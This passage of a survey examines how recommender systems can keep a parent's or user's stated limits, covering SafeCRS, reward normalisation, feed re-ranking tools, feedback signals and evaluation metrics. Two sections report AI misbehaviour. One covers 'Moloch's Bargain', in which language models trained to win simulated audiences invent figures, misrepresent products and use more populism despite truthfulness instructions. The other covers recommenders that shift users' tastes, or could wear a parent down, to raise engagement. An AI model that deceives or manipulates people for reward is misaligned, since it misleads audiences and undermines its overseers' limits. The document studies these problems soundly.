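The oracle then applies a hard veto, which sets a film's risk to 1 if the film has any of the warnings on the trait's list, whatever the severities. A film rated mild on both dimensions has a basic risk of (0.7 + 0.3)/3 ≈ 0.33, but its final risk is 1 if volunteers have reported jump scares and the trait's list includes them.

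A film counts as a violation if its final risk is at least 0.66. A film that is moderate on every dimension that matters to the trait scores 2/3, just over the threshold. The basic risk is an average, so a film with a severe rating can still score below the threshold, although Hao and colleagues write that the threshold corresponds to at least one severe rating. With the invented weights, a film with severely frightening scenes and mild violence scores (0.7 + 0.9)/3 ≈ 0.53 and passes. A mother who objects to both would want the oracle to use the higher of the two severities rather than their average.

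The veto helps the mother who worried about animals dying and had no label for it. One of the 20 traits covers this worry, with warnings such as "Does the dog die" and "Does a pet die". No Parent Guide dimension concerns animals, so the trait's weights are all zero and its risk depends entirely on the volunteers' answers. Vetoes can also be too broad. The trait for people who avoid horror vetoes any film with ghosts or clowns, which would rule out a gentle cartoon about a friendly ghost.

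### Where the limits in the conversations come from

The conversations come from Reddit, where people ask for films and others suggest some. Few of these people mention a sensitivity, so Hao and colleagues added one:

1. A language model reads the conversation and picks one trait from the 20, or none.
2. The program picks one of four or five prewritten sentences for that trait, such as "I'm squeamish, so nothing too graphic please."
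3. It inserts the sentence into the user's message.
4. The oracle scores the films that Reddit users suggested, to identify those that would now break the limit.

In one example, a Reddit user had just watched *Manchester by the Sea* and wanted more films that would make them think about life. The program added a request, absent from the original post, to avoid films that stigmatize mental illness. For the first training stage, the language model also received a list of recommended films and picked the trait they were most likely to violate.

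The paper's introduction describes sensitivities that a system infers from hints, but this dataset mainly tests limits that the user states outright in a stock sentence. The researchers acknowledge that it does not fully cover implicit concerns or ones that emerge over several messages. Each conversation also involves only one trait, whereas the request for the eight-year-old had several limits.

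The most common trait accounts for 44% of the conversations, and the ten rarest together account for less than 5%. Animal deaths account for 0.5%, or about six of the 1,212 test conversations if the test set has the same mix. The overall violation rate therefore barely reflects how well a system protects the mother who asks about animals.

### Two stages of training

SafeCRS starts from an ordinary open-weight language model. The researchers trained four such models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

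The first stage is *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. To make the examples, Hao and colleagues had GPT-4o write a list of films for each conversation and removed those the oracle marked as unsafe. Each example answer has two parts. The first identifies the user's sensitivity, lists the removed films with their risk scores and the reasons for removing them, and gives the number left. The second lists only the remaining films. This format trains the model to check a list against a limit before it gives its final recommendations.

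The second stage is reinforcement learning. For each conversation, the model writes eight lists, and each film in a list receives three rewards:

- Relevance: 1 if the film is among those that Reddit users suggested, and 0 otherwise.
- Safety: 0 if the film respects the limit, and a penalty if it doesn't. The penalty is 1/log₂(k + 1) at rank k, so a violation costs 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and about 0.29 in tenth.
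- Length: a bonus if the list has exactly ten films, and otherwise a penalty that grows with the difference. Without it, the model could avoid violations by recommending very little.

Training then makes the model more likely to recommend the films that did better than average. A further term keeps it close to the model from the first stage.

### Why the rewards are normalised before they are added

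Relevance rewards are rare because people on Reddit mention only a few of the films that would suit a request. Safety penalties are much more common at the start of training. If the system added the two, the penalties could outweigh the rewards.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains a problem with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the average total for the group of answers to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, the *advantage*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. Suppose there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. They are the same if the other answer earns both, so training encourages a half-success as strongly as a full success.

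GDPO normalises each reward separately, then adds the results. An answer that earns both rewards now has an advantage of 1.41, twice that of an answer that earns one. SafeCRS uses the same idea but computes the averages and standard deviations over all the films in a training batch instead of within each group.

Suppose a batch of 100 film recommendations contains 2 relevant films and 30 violations, and ignore the discount for rank. If the system adds the rewards first, a relevant film raises the total by as much as a violation lowers it. Because violations are fifteen times as common, about nine-tenths of the variation in the total comes from safety, and the model learns mostly to avoid violations. It could do this by recommending bland, safe films that nobody asked for.

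Normalising the rewards first changes the balance between them. The standard deviation is √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14 for relevance and √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46 for safety. After dividing by these, a relevant film adds about 7.1 units and a violation subtracts about 2.2. *MO-GRPO* (2025) identifies a similar problem, that GRPO favours whichever reward varies most, and also proposes normalising each reward.

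Normalising has useful side effects for a limit. It removes the units, so it makes no difference whether relevance is a rating or minutes watched. Sensitivity to units was a weakness of the weighted sum. The penalty per violation also grows as violations become rarer. When only 1% of the films are violations, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so each violation is penalised by about 10 units. A Lagrange multiplier would instead reduce the penalty once violations fell below the budget.

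A list can still make up for breaking the limit by being more relevant, and sometimes the two rewards cancel out. Suppose two of three lists are safe but irrelevant, and the third is relevant but breaks the limit. Every list then has a total reward of 1, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives non-zero advantages in a case like this. It does for each reward separately, but with equal weights those advantages cancel exactly when added, so whether training favors relevance or safety depends entirely on the weights.

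Hao and colleagues give inconsistent values for those weights. They list 30 for relevance and 0.1 for safety in one appendix, but a default of 1 for safety in another, where they also report that the results barely depend on the safety weight. In that test, raising it from 0.5 to 2 cut violations in the top ten from 1.1% to 0.6% and slightly reduced relevance.

Liu and colleagues also found that weights can be an unreliable way to set priorities. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems in short answers, and it is easy to keep answers short if they needn't be correct. Cutting the weight on shortness from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often answers exceeded the length limit. Rewarding shortness only when the answer was correct worked better. A film service could similarly reward relevance only when a film respects the stated limit, which would give that limit priority during training.

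The evidence for GDPO comes from other tasks. For example, a small model trained with GDPO solved 29.4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 23.1% with GRPO, and exceeded the length limit less often. Hao and colleagues did not train a version of SafeCRS that adds the rewards before normalising them, so nobody knows how much separate normalisation helps it recommend films.

### Results on films

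The table compares SafeCRS with systems that were not specially trained to respect personal limits. Recall@10 is the share of the Reddit users' suggestions that appear among the system's first ten films. NDCG@10 also gives more credit to matches near the top. Both are low for every system, because a good film that nobody on Reddit mentioned counts as a miss. The last column is the share of the first five films that violate the user's limits, according to the oracle.

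| System | Recall@10 | NDCG@10 | Violations in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBCRS (older type, fixed catalogue) | 0.077 | 0.042 | 53.8% |
| GPT-4 | 0.113 | 0.066 | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o with data on similar users' tastes | 0.122 | 0.072 | 40.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.138 | 0.082 | 35.1% |
| SafeCRS, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.092 | 0.060 | 0.1% |
| SafeCRS, Qwen3-8B | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.1% |
| SafeCRS, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.100 | 0.059 | 1.8% |
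| SafeCRS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.111 | 0.074 | 1.2% |

The paper's headline figure, a 96.5% reduction in violations, compares the violation rate of the Llama-3.1-8B version of SafeCRS (1.22%) with that of GPT-5.2 (35.08%), the baseline with the best recommendations. Although GPT-5.2 had no extra training for the task, its Recall@10 was about a quarter higher than that of SafeCRS. Compared with the same Llama model before training, SafeCRS reduced violations by 94%.

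The next table shows the effect of each training stage. Each cell gives Recall@10, then violations in the top five.

| Model | Before training | After fine-tuning | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.001 / 5.6% | 0.073 / 1.8% | 0.092 / 0.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.027 / 12.5% | 0.092 / 1.4% | 0.095 / 0.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.068 / 22.6% | 0.080 / 3.4% | 0.100 / 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.068 / 21.8% | 0.106 / 2.2% | 0.111 / 1.2% |

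Fine-tuning usually accounts for most of the improvement on both measures. Part of the gain in Recall is probably unrelated to safety, since the models were learning from lists written by GPT-4o, a much stronger recommender. Separating the two effects would require fine-tuning a model on the same lists without removing the unsafe films. Violations also can't be judged alone, because the untrained 0.5-billion-parameter model had far fewer than GPT-5.2 but almost never matched a Reddit suggestion.

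Hao and colleagues conclude that safety and relevance needn't conflict if the rewards are properly separated. This may follow from how they built their dataset. They refer to the "retained" Reddit suggestions, which implies that they dropped the ones that broke the limit. If so, a forbidden film can never count as relevant, and a model that avoids forbidden films has more room on its list for films that could be relevant. In the warfarin experiment, by contrast, obeying the constraint always meant giving up a possible reward.

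The comparison also omits an obvious competitor, GPT-5.2 with the oracle as a filter. The service could request about 15 films from GPT-5.2, delete those that fail the oracle's check, and show the first ten that remain. The violation rate would be zero by the oracle's standard. If the reference films are all safe, the filter would delete no matches, so Recall@10 would stay at 0.138 or rise. The filter would then beat SafeCRS on both measures on this benchmark. The service would still have to identify the right trait from the conversation, but that looks feasible, since annotators agreed with the language model's choice of trait in 93.3% of the cases they checked.

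Some of the lowest violation rates are also doubtful. For the smallest SafeCRS model, the oracle had complete records for only 91.7% of the top-ten films. Hao and colleagues write that they treat films without complete records as unsafe, which would make the violation rate at least 8.3%, but they report 0.06%. The reported rates therefore seem to leave these films out. Hao and colleagues also report a score that weights violations by rank. For the same model, that score is possible only if at least 6.4% of the top five films were violations, but the reported rate is 0.11%. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind the headline result, don't have this second inconsistency.

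Two small human checks gave different results. In a study of 150 cases, annotators who looked at the top-ten lists of two SafeCRS models put the violation rate at about 0.4%, which is very low but higher than the oracle's figures for the same models (0.06% and 0.22%). In another study of 50 cases, annotators judged that the Reddit suggestions that had passed the oracle respected the limit in only 74% of cases. The researchers describe conflicts as rare, but a quarter of the cases is a lot. The first study counted films and the second counted whole cases, which probably explains only part of the gap.

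Despite these doubts, the drop from over 20% to about 1% in the Llama model is too large to dismiss. A fairly small model can learn to respect a stated limit far more often than a general-purpose model does by default. The researchers repeated the method on video games with a different set of ratings.

### Re-ranking a feed by chosen values

Other systems apply the user's wishes when ranking items, without changing the recommender. The browser extension Alexandria (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) reorders a person's feed on the social network X. It offers 78 values, from "Wisdom" and "Adding humor" to "Offensive Content or Behavior". The researchers started with 145 values from six published frameworks, removed those that a single post can't express, and merged those that usually occurred together.

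It works in four steps:

1. The user chooses values and gives each a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more).
2. The extension scrolls through the feed in the background and collects about 70 posts.
3. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates how strongly each post reflects each chosen value: 0 for not at all, 1 for weakly and 2 for strongly.
4. The extension multiplies each rating by the user's weight, adds up the results for each post, and sorts the posts by the total.

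This takes five to ten seconds, so the user can change a weight and quickly see the effect. Nobody has to collect examples or train anything. In a study with 257 people, participants reordered their feeds about seven times on average.

The weighted total has the same weakness as in BCTS. Suppose the mother sets humour to 1 and offensive content to −1, the strongest setting. A post that is very funny and mildly offensive scores 2 − 1 = 1, and a harmless post that reflects neither value scores 0, so the offensive post ranks higher. Even a very low score only moves a post down the page, so the child will still see it if she scrolls far enough.

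The labels aren't accurate enough for a ban either. Kolluri and colleagues compared the model with the average of five human raters on 12 of the values, and the two agreed on whether a post reflected a value 81.2% of the time. The model's ratings were closer to the average than a single person's typically were, and the raters often disagreed, most of all about "Spam, Reposts, Bots" and "Long-term orientation". Part of the error therefore probably reflects real disagreement about what counts. The labels are accurate enough for ranking posts, but a parent who wants no violence at all would see far too many mistakes.

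Reordering also can't add anything. If all 70 posts are unsuitable, the extension can only put the least unsuitable one first.

### Putting the rule on the user's side

Sato (2026), in *AgentRecommender*, published in September, deals with this last problem. The method runs on the user's side and needs no cooperation from the service. It uses the lists of related items that many services show on each item's page, and it explores them with a language-model agent, a program in which the model chooses the next action. The user writes the rule in ordinary words. When the user opens a film's page:

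1. The agent collects the ten related films that the service shows there.
2. The language model reads the titles and the user's rule, and picks the film whose own page is most likely to lead to suitable ones.
3. The agent opens that page in the background and adds its ten related films to the pool.
4. After eight such visits, the model chooses the final ten films from the pool.

If the child opens a horror film and the ten related films are all horror, a filter would leave nothing and re-ranking would only change their order. The agent could pick the mildest, find a spooky comedy on that film's page, and reach family films from there. With eight visits, the pool can contain up to 90 films.

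Sato tested the method on 100 users from each of three public datasets. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna, and its task was to add variety or balance. The iAgent baseline uses a language model to reorder the service's list.

| Task | Service's own list | iAgent | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% of lists | 0% | 68% |
| Number of film genres in the list | 5.5 | 5.5 | 8.9 |
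| Number of music genres in the list | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Five cheap and five expensive household products | 16% of lists | 16% | 64% |

iAgent scores the same as the service on every task because changing the order of ten items doesn't change which items they are. AgentRecommender did much better even with a single extra visit. It had no labels to work with. Sato removed the release years from the film titles, so the model had to know roughly when each film came out. Prices were harder to guess from product names, and success on that task levelled off at around 60% however many pages the agent opened.

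None of these tasks involved a ban. A ban is simpler in one way, since the agent can leave out anything doubtful, but a list with nine suitable films and one forbidden one would almost meet the target in Sato's tests while still breaking the mother's rule. Sato also reports no measure of relevance. Sato expects the films to be related to the starting point because they are at most eight links away, but a film eight links away can have little in common with the one the child chose.

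### What training adds and what it costs

A trained model needs no extra page visits or labelling calls when the user asks for a film. It can also be small, so each request takes little compute, and its training has included leaving out unsuitable films while still answering the rest of the request.

Most of the work in SafeCRS comes before anyone uses it. It needed content ratings for thousands of films, about 19,000 training conversations, lists from a stronger model and two rounds of training. If a parent has a concern outside the 20 traits, somebody has to define a new trait and probably retrain the model. The model also has little information about films released after its training.

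Alexandria and AgentRecommender avoid all of that but require more computation for each request. AgentRecommender visits eight pages and calls a language model nine times to produce a single list, unless it can reuse pages saved from earlier browsing. Both systems also depend on the information a general-purpose model has or can infer about each item, and there is no fixed record to check the model's judgement against.

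A better design for a strict limit on films would probably combine the parts. A language model would turn the mother's sentence into traits for her to confirm. An oracle built on content ratings would then remove the films that break her limit, and agent-style exploration could find replacements if too few were left. Training would mainly help to produce lists with few films the filter would remove, and to handle items that have no ratings.

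Limits written in ordinary words are also easy to change. The mother can reword her sentence in seconds when her daughter turns ten, but her daughter can do the same unless the service prevents it.

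## Feedback after release, and who may change the rule

Once the account is in use, the service receives far more feedback than the mother gave it at the start, and nearly all of it comes from her daughter. Some of it could help correct mistakes in the learned limit, but some could gradually undo the limit.

### What each signal can teach

Clicks and viewing time are the most plentiful signals, and a recommender learns from them quickly. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran TikTok's app on simulated phones. Accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through 200 recommended videos, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. The share of the 200 videos that were on the topic was 44.5% for cooking and the same for sports betting. For an account that skipped everything, it was 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for sports betting.

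But clicks are evidence of taste, not of the mother's limit. Suppose the child's enjoyment of a film is the only thing that affects whether she clicks on it. Any record of clicks is then equally likely whether her mother forbids horror or allows it, so Bayes' rule gives

P(forbidden | clicks) = P(clicks | forbidden) × P(forbidden) / P(clicks) = P(forbidden)

After a million clicks, the service knows no more about the limit than it did at the start.

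A limit that people set for themselves affects their clicks, but often too little to notice, especially when the temptation is strong. Suppose a man who is trying to give up betting videos watches 70% of those he sees, and a contented fan watches 75%, a difference of one video in 20. If both men watch only 40% of cooking videos, the service will recommend betting videos to both.

Other signals carry more information about a limit:

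| Signal | Usually comes from | What it can teach about the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, viewing time | The child | Little or nothing |
| Rating | The child | Whether she regrets watching, mixed up with whether the film was any good |
| Survey | Whoever answers | Whatever the question asks, including the limit itself |
| "Not interested" button | The child | That she doesn't want the film, but not why |
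| Report | Anyone | That someone thinks the film breaks the service's own rules |
| Verdict | The mother | Whether she allows the film |

A survey the next morning could distinguish the two men by asking whether they were glad they had watched. Ratings are less direct, and systems often use them incorrectly. In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) repeat an old complaint that researchers treat the gap between one star and two as equal to the gap between four and five, although users never agreed to that. They also object that the field treats behaviour as the truth about what people want.

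A child may press "not interested" because she has seen the film, because it looks dull or because it frightened her. Only the last reason bears on her mother's limit, and by then the service has already recommended the film. For enforcing that limit, one judgment from the mother is more useful than any number of button presses from her daughter.

### Asking the mother during use

Verdicts are scarce because they take up the mother's time. Balakrishnan and colleagues left asking questions during use to later work, and the difficulty is deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

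The costs used earlier to set the filter's threshold suggest a rule. Let p be the probability that the mother would allow a film, let a needless exclusion cost 1, and let a violation cost L. If a question costs q, the expected costs are:

- L × (1 − p) for showing the film
- p for withholding it
- q for asking.

The service should ask when q, the loss from interrupting the mother, is smaller than the expected loss from either showing or withholding the film. With L = 9 and q = 0.2, it should withhold films with p below 0.2, show those with p above about 0.98, and ask about the rest. A question is most useful at p = 0.9, where showing and withholding both have an expected loss of 0.9. If q is above 0.9, the service should never ask. This rule slightly undervalues questions, because her answer about one violent cartoon also helps the service judge others. While it waits for a reply, the service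 can show something it is sure about.

Lindner and colleagues' algorithm and MORAL already choose which questions to ask, but they ask them only before the system is in use. In a live account, the questions would continue, and each answer would update the permissibility estimates that BCTS keeps fixed.

Asking only when the system is unsure leaves its confident mistakes in place. If the service gives a forbidden film a p of 0.99, it will never ask the mother about that film under the rule above. She would also need to check some recommendations at random. If 1% of recommendations are violations and she checks five a week, she will find a violation about once every 20 weeks on average.

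### When the system changes what people like

A recommender that learns from someone for months can also change that person's tastes. Suppose showing a child a varied selection of films earns 0.5 in reward each evening. Showing her a monster franchise earns 0.3 for the first ten evenings, then 0.8 once she has become a fan. A system that maximises tonight's reward picks variety. Over 30 evenings, however, variety earns 15 and the franchise earns 10 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.8 = 19, so a system that maximises the month's total will turn her into a monster fan, even if nobody intended it to.

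Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) study this incentive in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. Ordinary engagement measures don't capture changes in preferences, so a system that completely overwrote someone's preferences would still score well if the person stayed engaged.

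They propose estimating such shifts before releasing a recommender, and penalising them:

1. Collect records of the lists that past users saw and the items they chose.
2. Train a model to estimate a user's preferences, u, from that history. Nobody can observe u directly, so a fixed formula turns it into predicted choices, and training adjusts the model until these match the real ones.
3. Simulate the new recommender. It produces a list, the model predicts a choice, both join the history, and the process repeats.
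4. Simulate a recommender that picks items at random. Carroll and colleagues use the result as a rough guide to how preferences would develop "naturally", without a recommender steering them.
5. Train the new recommender on a reward that values each chosen item x by three sets of preferences: the user's preferences now, at the start, and after natural development.

With equal weights, as in their experiments, the reward is

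x · u(now) + x · u(start) + x · u(natural)

Once the child is a fan, a monster film might score 0.8 by her present taste but only 0.3 by each of the other two, for a total of 1.4. If the varied selection scores 0.5 by each of the three, its total is 1.5, so turning her into a fan no longer produces the higher total.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could look up. They designed the simulation so that users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more reward from them. The table gives average totals over 1,000 runs. "Short-sighted" systems maximise the immediate reward.

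| Items valued by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon system earned the most engagement, with recommendations that the same users would have found worthless by their original tastes. The short-sighted system also shifted users' tastes, though less, so short-sightedness alone doesn't prevent the problem. With the penalty, the long-horizon system stayed much closer to both reference points, but its engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

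Those figures depend on perfect knowledge of how preferences develop. When the researchers trained the systems on their learned model, the penalised system had a true sum of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The model's estimates ranked the two correctly, but they were most inflated for the unpenalised system, which a designer would most want to catch. Its estimated sum was 7.17, more than twice the true one.

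The simulation shows that the method can work where the incentive exists, but not how strong the incentive is for real users. The reference points are a poor substitute for the mother's limit. A random recommender would show a nine-year-old some horror films, and if the child already loves horror, her starting preferences favour them too. The penalty would also discourage healthy changes, such as growing out of horror. It is better suited to the films the mother allows, because a system could still narrow her daughter's tastes among those even with a filter in place.

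The mother's opinions could shift too. If a long-horizon system lost reward whenever she refused a film, it might earn more by sending her borderline cases until she gave in. Carroll and colleagues don't study this case, but the incentive has the same form as those they do study. A designer could avoid it by having a separate program, trained without regard to viewing time, choose which films to ask her about.

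### Moloch's Bargain

Feedback can also weaken a limit stated in the system's instructions. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Every prompt included an instruction to stay true to the source.

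For each source, a model wrote two messages. Twenty people, simulated by GPT-4o-mini from short character descriptions, read both, gave their thoughts and each chose one. In the simpler training method, the model learned to reproduce the message most of them chose. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict their thoughts.

After training with text feedback, Qwen won 50.5% of contests against its untrained version in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama won 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4% respectively. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check new messages for several kinds of bad behaviour. The table gives the share of messages with each kind before and after this training.

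| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Elections: figures not in the source | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media: figures not in the source | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one case, a trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. El and Zou call such figures "disinformation", which is a strong word when the test only detects numbers that don't appear in the source.

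Nobody rewarded the models for inventing things, but a small advantage with the audience is enough to make inventions more common. Suppose 2% of messages contain an invention, and those messages win 60% of their contests. Inventions will then appear in about 2.4% of the winning messages, which the model learns to copy, so the rate rises by a fifth in one round.

The abstract's headline figures combine results from different training runs. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism, but the gain comes from Llama with text feedback and the increases come from Qwen with the simpler method. The same Llama run produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populism. The abstract's sales figures, a 6.3% gain and 14.0% more deception, also come from two different training methods. All the gains are percentage points above an even win rate in simulated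 contests, not growth in actual sales or votes.

The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by character, misrepresentation still rose by 18% on average and populism by 19%. The rate of invented figures in election messages did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. There is some evidence that the persuasion carries over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 choices.

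The instructions to stay truthful did not prevent the increases, but they may have reduced them. El and Zou did not train a version without the instructions for comparison. In a film service, a language model trained on the child's clicks could gradually give less weight to her mother's sentence, even though it is still in the prompt. A separate filter whose rules don't change with the clicks would catch many of these failures.

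### Do the buttons work?

Large platforms already let users reject recommendations. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) tested how well this works, using automated YouTube accounts. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then used a single strategy to remove the topic from its recommendations, such as disliking videos or deleting them from its history. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page on average. No strategy made much difference to the recommendations beside a playing video. In a survey of 300 American adults who used YouTube, 44% didn't know the "Not interested" button existed.

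Mozilla's audit, *Does This Button Work?*, reached a much more negative conclusion about YouTube's user controls. For the audit, 22,722 volunteers shared data on their YouTube use. According to Liu and colleagues, a browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button, which pressed one of YouTube's own buttons at random. DataEthics' *Investigation shows that YouTube's user controls are ineffective* reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, while "Dislike" and "Not interested" prevented only 12%. Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds* gives 11% for "Not interested".

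The audits measured different things, which probably explains much of the gap between 88% and about 12%. The automated accounts rejected one topic repeatedly and did nothing to contradict those rejections. Mozilla's volunteers used YouTube as they liked, and Liu and colleagues point out that some may have kept watching videos similar to those they had rejected. The 88% reduction is therefore closer to what a very persistent user can get from the button, and 12% is closer to what ordinary users get.

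Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok experiment supports this explanation. They copied the viewing history of an account that had watched a topic onto new accounts, then varied how those accounts behaved over the next 200 videos. In a first test with cooking, the topic made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that marked each cooking video "Not interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history of watching cooking. But the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or press and hold the video.

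The researchers then ran the experiment five times each for cooking, fitness and sports betting, and added a third stage in which some accounts began watching the topic again. They counted it as a relapse when one of these accounts received significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting it.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
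| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

When a cooking fan who had tired of recipes starts clicking on them again, the feed should bring them back, because tastes change. It would be a failure for the feed to do the same with gambling content for someone trying to stop gambling. The button records a preference, which later behaviour can outweigh. A limit would have to stay in force even when the person lapses, because it exists to prevent those lapses.

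TikTok also offers keyword filters, which are closer to a rule, but Kaplan and colleagues did not test them. Research tools such as Alexandria and AgentRecommender let a person state wishes more fully, but the same person can rewrite those wishes at any time.

### Who may loosen the limit

The service can let the daughter's clicks change its estimates of her taste, but let only the mother's verdicts change the limit. A doctor who sets limits for a patient's treatment is in a position similar to the mother's, although an adult patient can usually refuse the treatment.

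Most people who use recommenders have nobody in the mother's role. Mattei advised users who set their own limits, "You have to express your virtues and stick to them", but people who could do that reliably would have little need for the software. Another option, which VentureBeat reports some technology executives have tried, is to ask a friend or relative to set and control the rules.

The argument for letting users bind themselves is that people sometimes know in advance when their judgement will be poor. The man who blocks betting videos on Sunday morning can think about his whole month, but on Saturday night he may think only about the match. Without a binding rule, the system follows whatever he clicks at the time. Preference shift strengthens the argument, because what the system has shown him may be part of why he wants to remove the limit.

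The main argument against it is that the later choice may be the better one. He may have set the rule in a bad mood, or the filter may block a video about getting help with gambling because it mentions betting. If he can't change the rule, he can't correct such mistakes. A friend who controls the settings could also abuse that power, particularly in a relationship where one person already controls the other. And it is hard to see why what he decided on Sunday should automatically override what he wants on Saturday.

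A delay would partly address each argument. The service could apply a stricter rule at once and a looser one only after, say, 48 hours. The man could still loosen his rule, but the change would not take effect during the match. The service would need a faster way to handle errors, such as letting him watch one wrongly blocked video without changing the rule. The right delay depends on what is at stake, and some limits, such as a preference for more variety, don't need one.

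A limit that suits a nine-year-old would be hard to defend for a seventeen-year-old, so the service should ask the mother to renew it now and then and let her hand some of the decisions to her daughter.

### Is ethics in the algorithm enough?

In all of these arrangements, the company still controls the software. Machidon (2025) argues in *Beyond Algorethics* that this is why ethical design can't solve the problem alone. "Algorethics" is a term from Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, for building ethical principles into algorithms. Machidon considers it necessary but inadequate, mainly because recommenders reduce people to what the software can measure and serve businesses that profit from engagement. Platforms are therefore unlikely to adopt safeguards that reduce engagement unless someone requires them to.

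Machidon proposes combining regulation, interdisciplinary research and education. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to assess and reduce risks, including those to children. He wants regulators to go further and require specific protections in the design of recommenders, especially for minors. He also wants schools to teach how recommenders influence people, much as many schools teach bicycle safety.

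The point about incentives is persuasive, because a parental slider protects a child only if the company offers it and keeps it working. The 30% loss of engagement in Carroll and colleagues' simulation suggests why a company might not. The point about measurement is weaker against a parent's limit, because the service can follow the mother's verdicts with an adequate description of the films, without a full account of who the child is.

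The best reply to Machidon is that his own remedies depend on technical work. A regulator who requires platforms to respect a parent's limit needs a method that can do this and a way to check that platforms comply. Machidon largely accepts this, since he calls for algorithmic protections and standard methods of evaluation. So the disagreement is mostly about priorities and whether engineers can make much progress before the law changes. User-side tools such as AgentRecommender suggest that engineers can make some progress before then.

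Laws and better algorithms would not settle who decides what the limits are for. Said and colleagues support a participatory approach, in which users and others affected by a recommender help design and evaluate it, and designers give up some of their power to set its goals. For the film service, that could mean asking parents and older children which limits the account should offer and who should be able to lift them.

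## Measuring whether the constraint is kept

Counting the forbidden films that the film service recommends shows whether it keeps the mother's limit, but the count alone can mislead, because a service can avoid violations by recommending nothing or by offering the same approved cartoon every evening. Counting only the suitable films it finds is also misleading, because listing the whole catalogue, including horror, would get a perfect score. An evaluation therefore needs at least one number for compliance and one for usefulness.

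### Scoring a list of films

Suppose the catalogue has three films that would suit the child and that her mother allows. The service recommends five films:

| Rank | Film | Suits the child | Mother's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Horror film | No | Forbidden |
| 2 | Adventure | Yes | Allowed |
| 3 | Documentary | No | Allowed |
| 4 | Musical | No | Allowed |
| 5 | Cartoon | Yes | Allowed |

The violation count is 1 and the violation rate is 1/5, or 20%. Recall@k is the share of all suitable films that appear in the first k places, so Recall@5 is 2/3.

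NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also depends on the order. A suitable film at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the score, which is 1 in first place, 0.63 in second, 0.5 in third and 0.39 in fifth. This list scores 0.63 + 0.39 = 1.02. The best possible list has the three suitable films first and scores 1 + 0.63 + 0.5 = 2.13, so NDCG@5 is 1.02/2.13 ≈ 0.48.

If the service swaps the horror film and the cartoon, NDCG@5 rises to 0.77, while recall and the violation rate stay the same. But the child is less likely to pick the horror film in fifth place, so Hao and colleagues also add up the violations using NDCG's discount for rank. The swap lowers this discounted sum from 1 to 0.39.

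The violation rate per film can make a system look safer than it is, because a family sees whole lists. If each recommended film independently has a 1% chance of violating the constraint, a list of ten contains at least one violation with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%.

Hao and colleagues' results on video games show why one number isn't enough. The table gives some of them.

| System | Recall@5 | Violations in top 5 |
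|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 with data on similar users' tastes | 0.004 | 0.2% |
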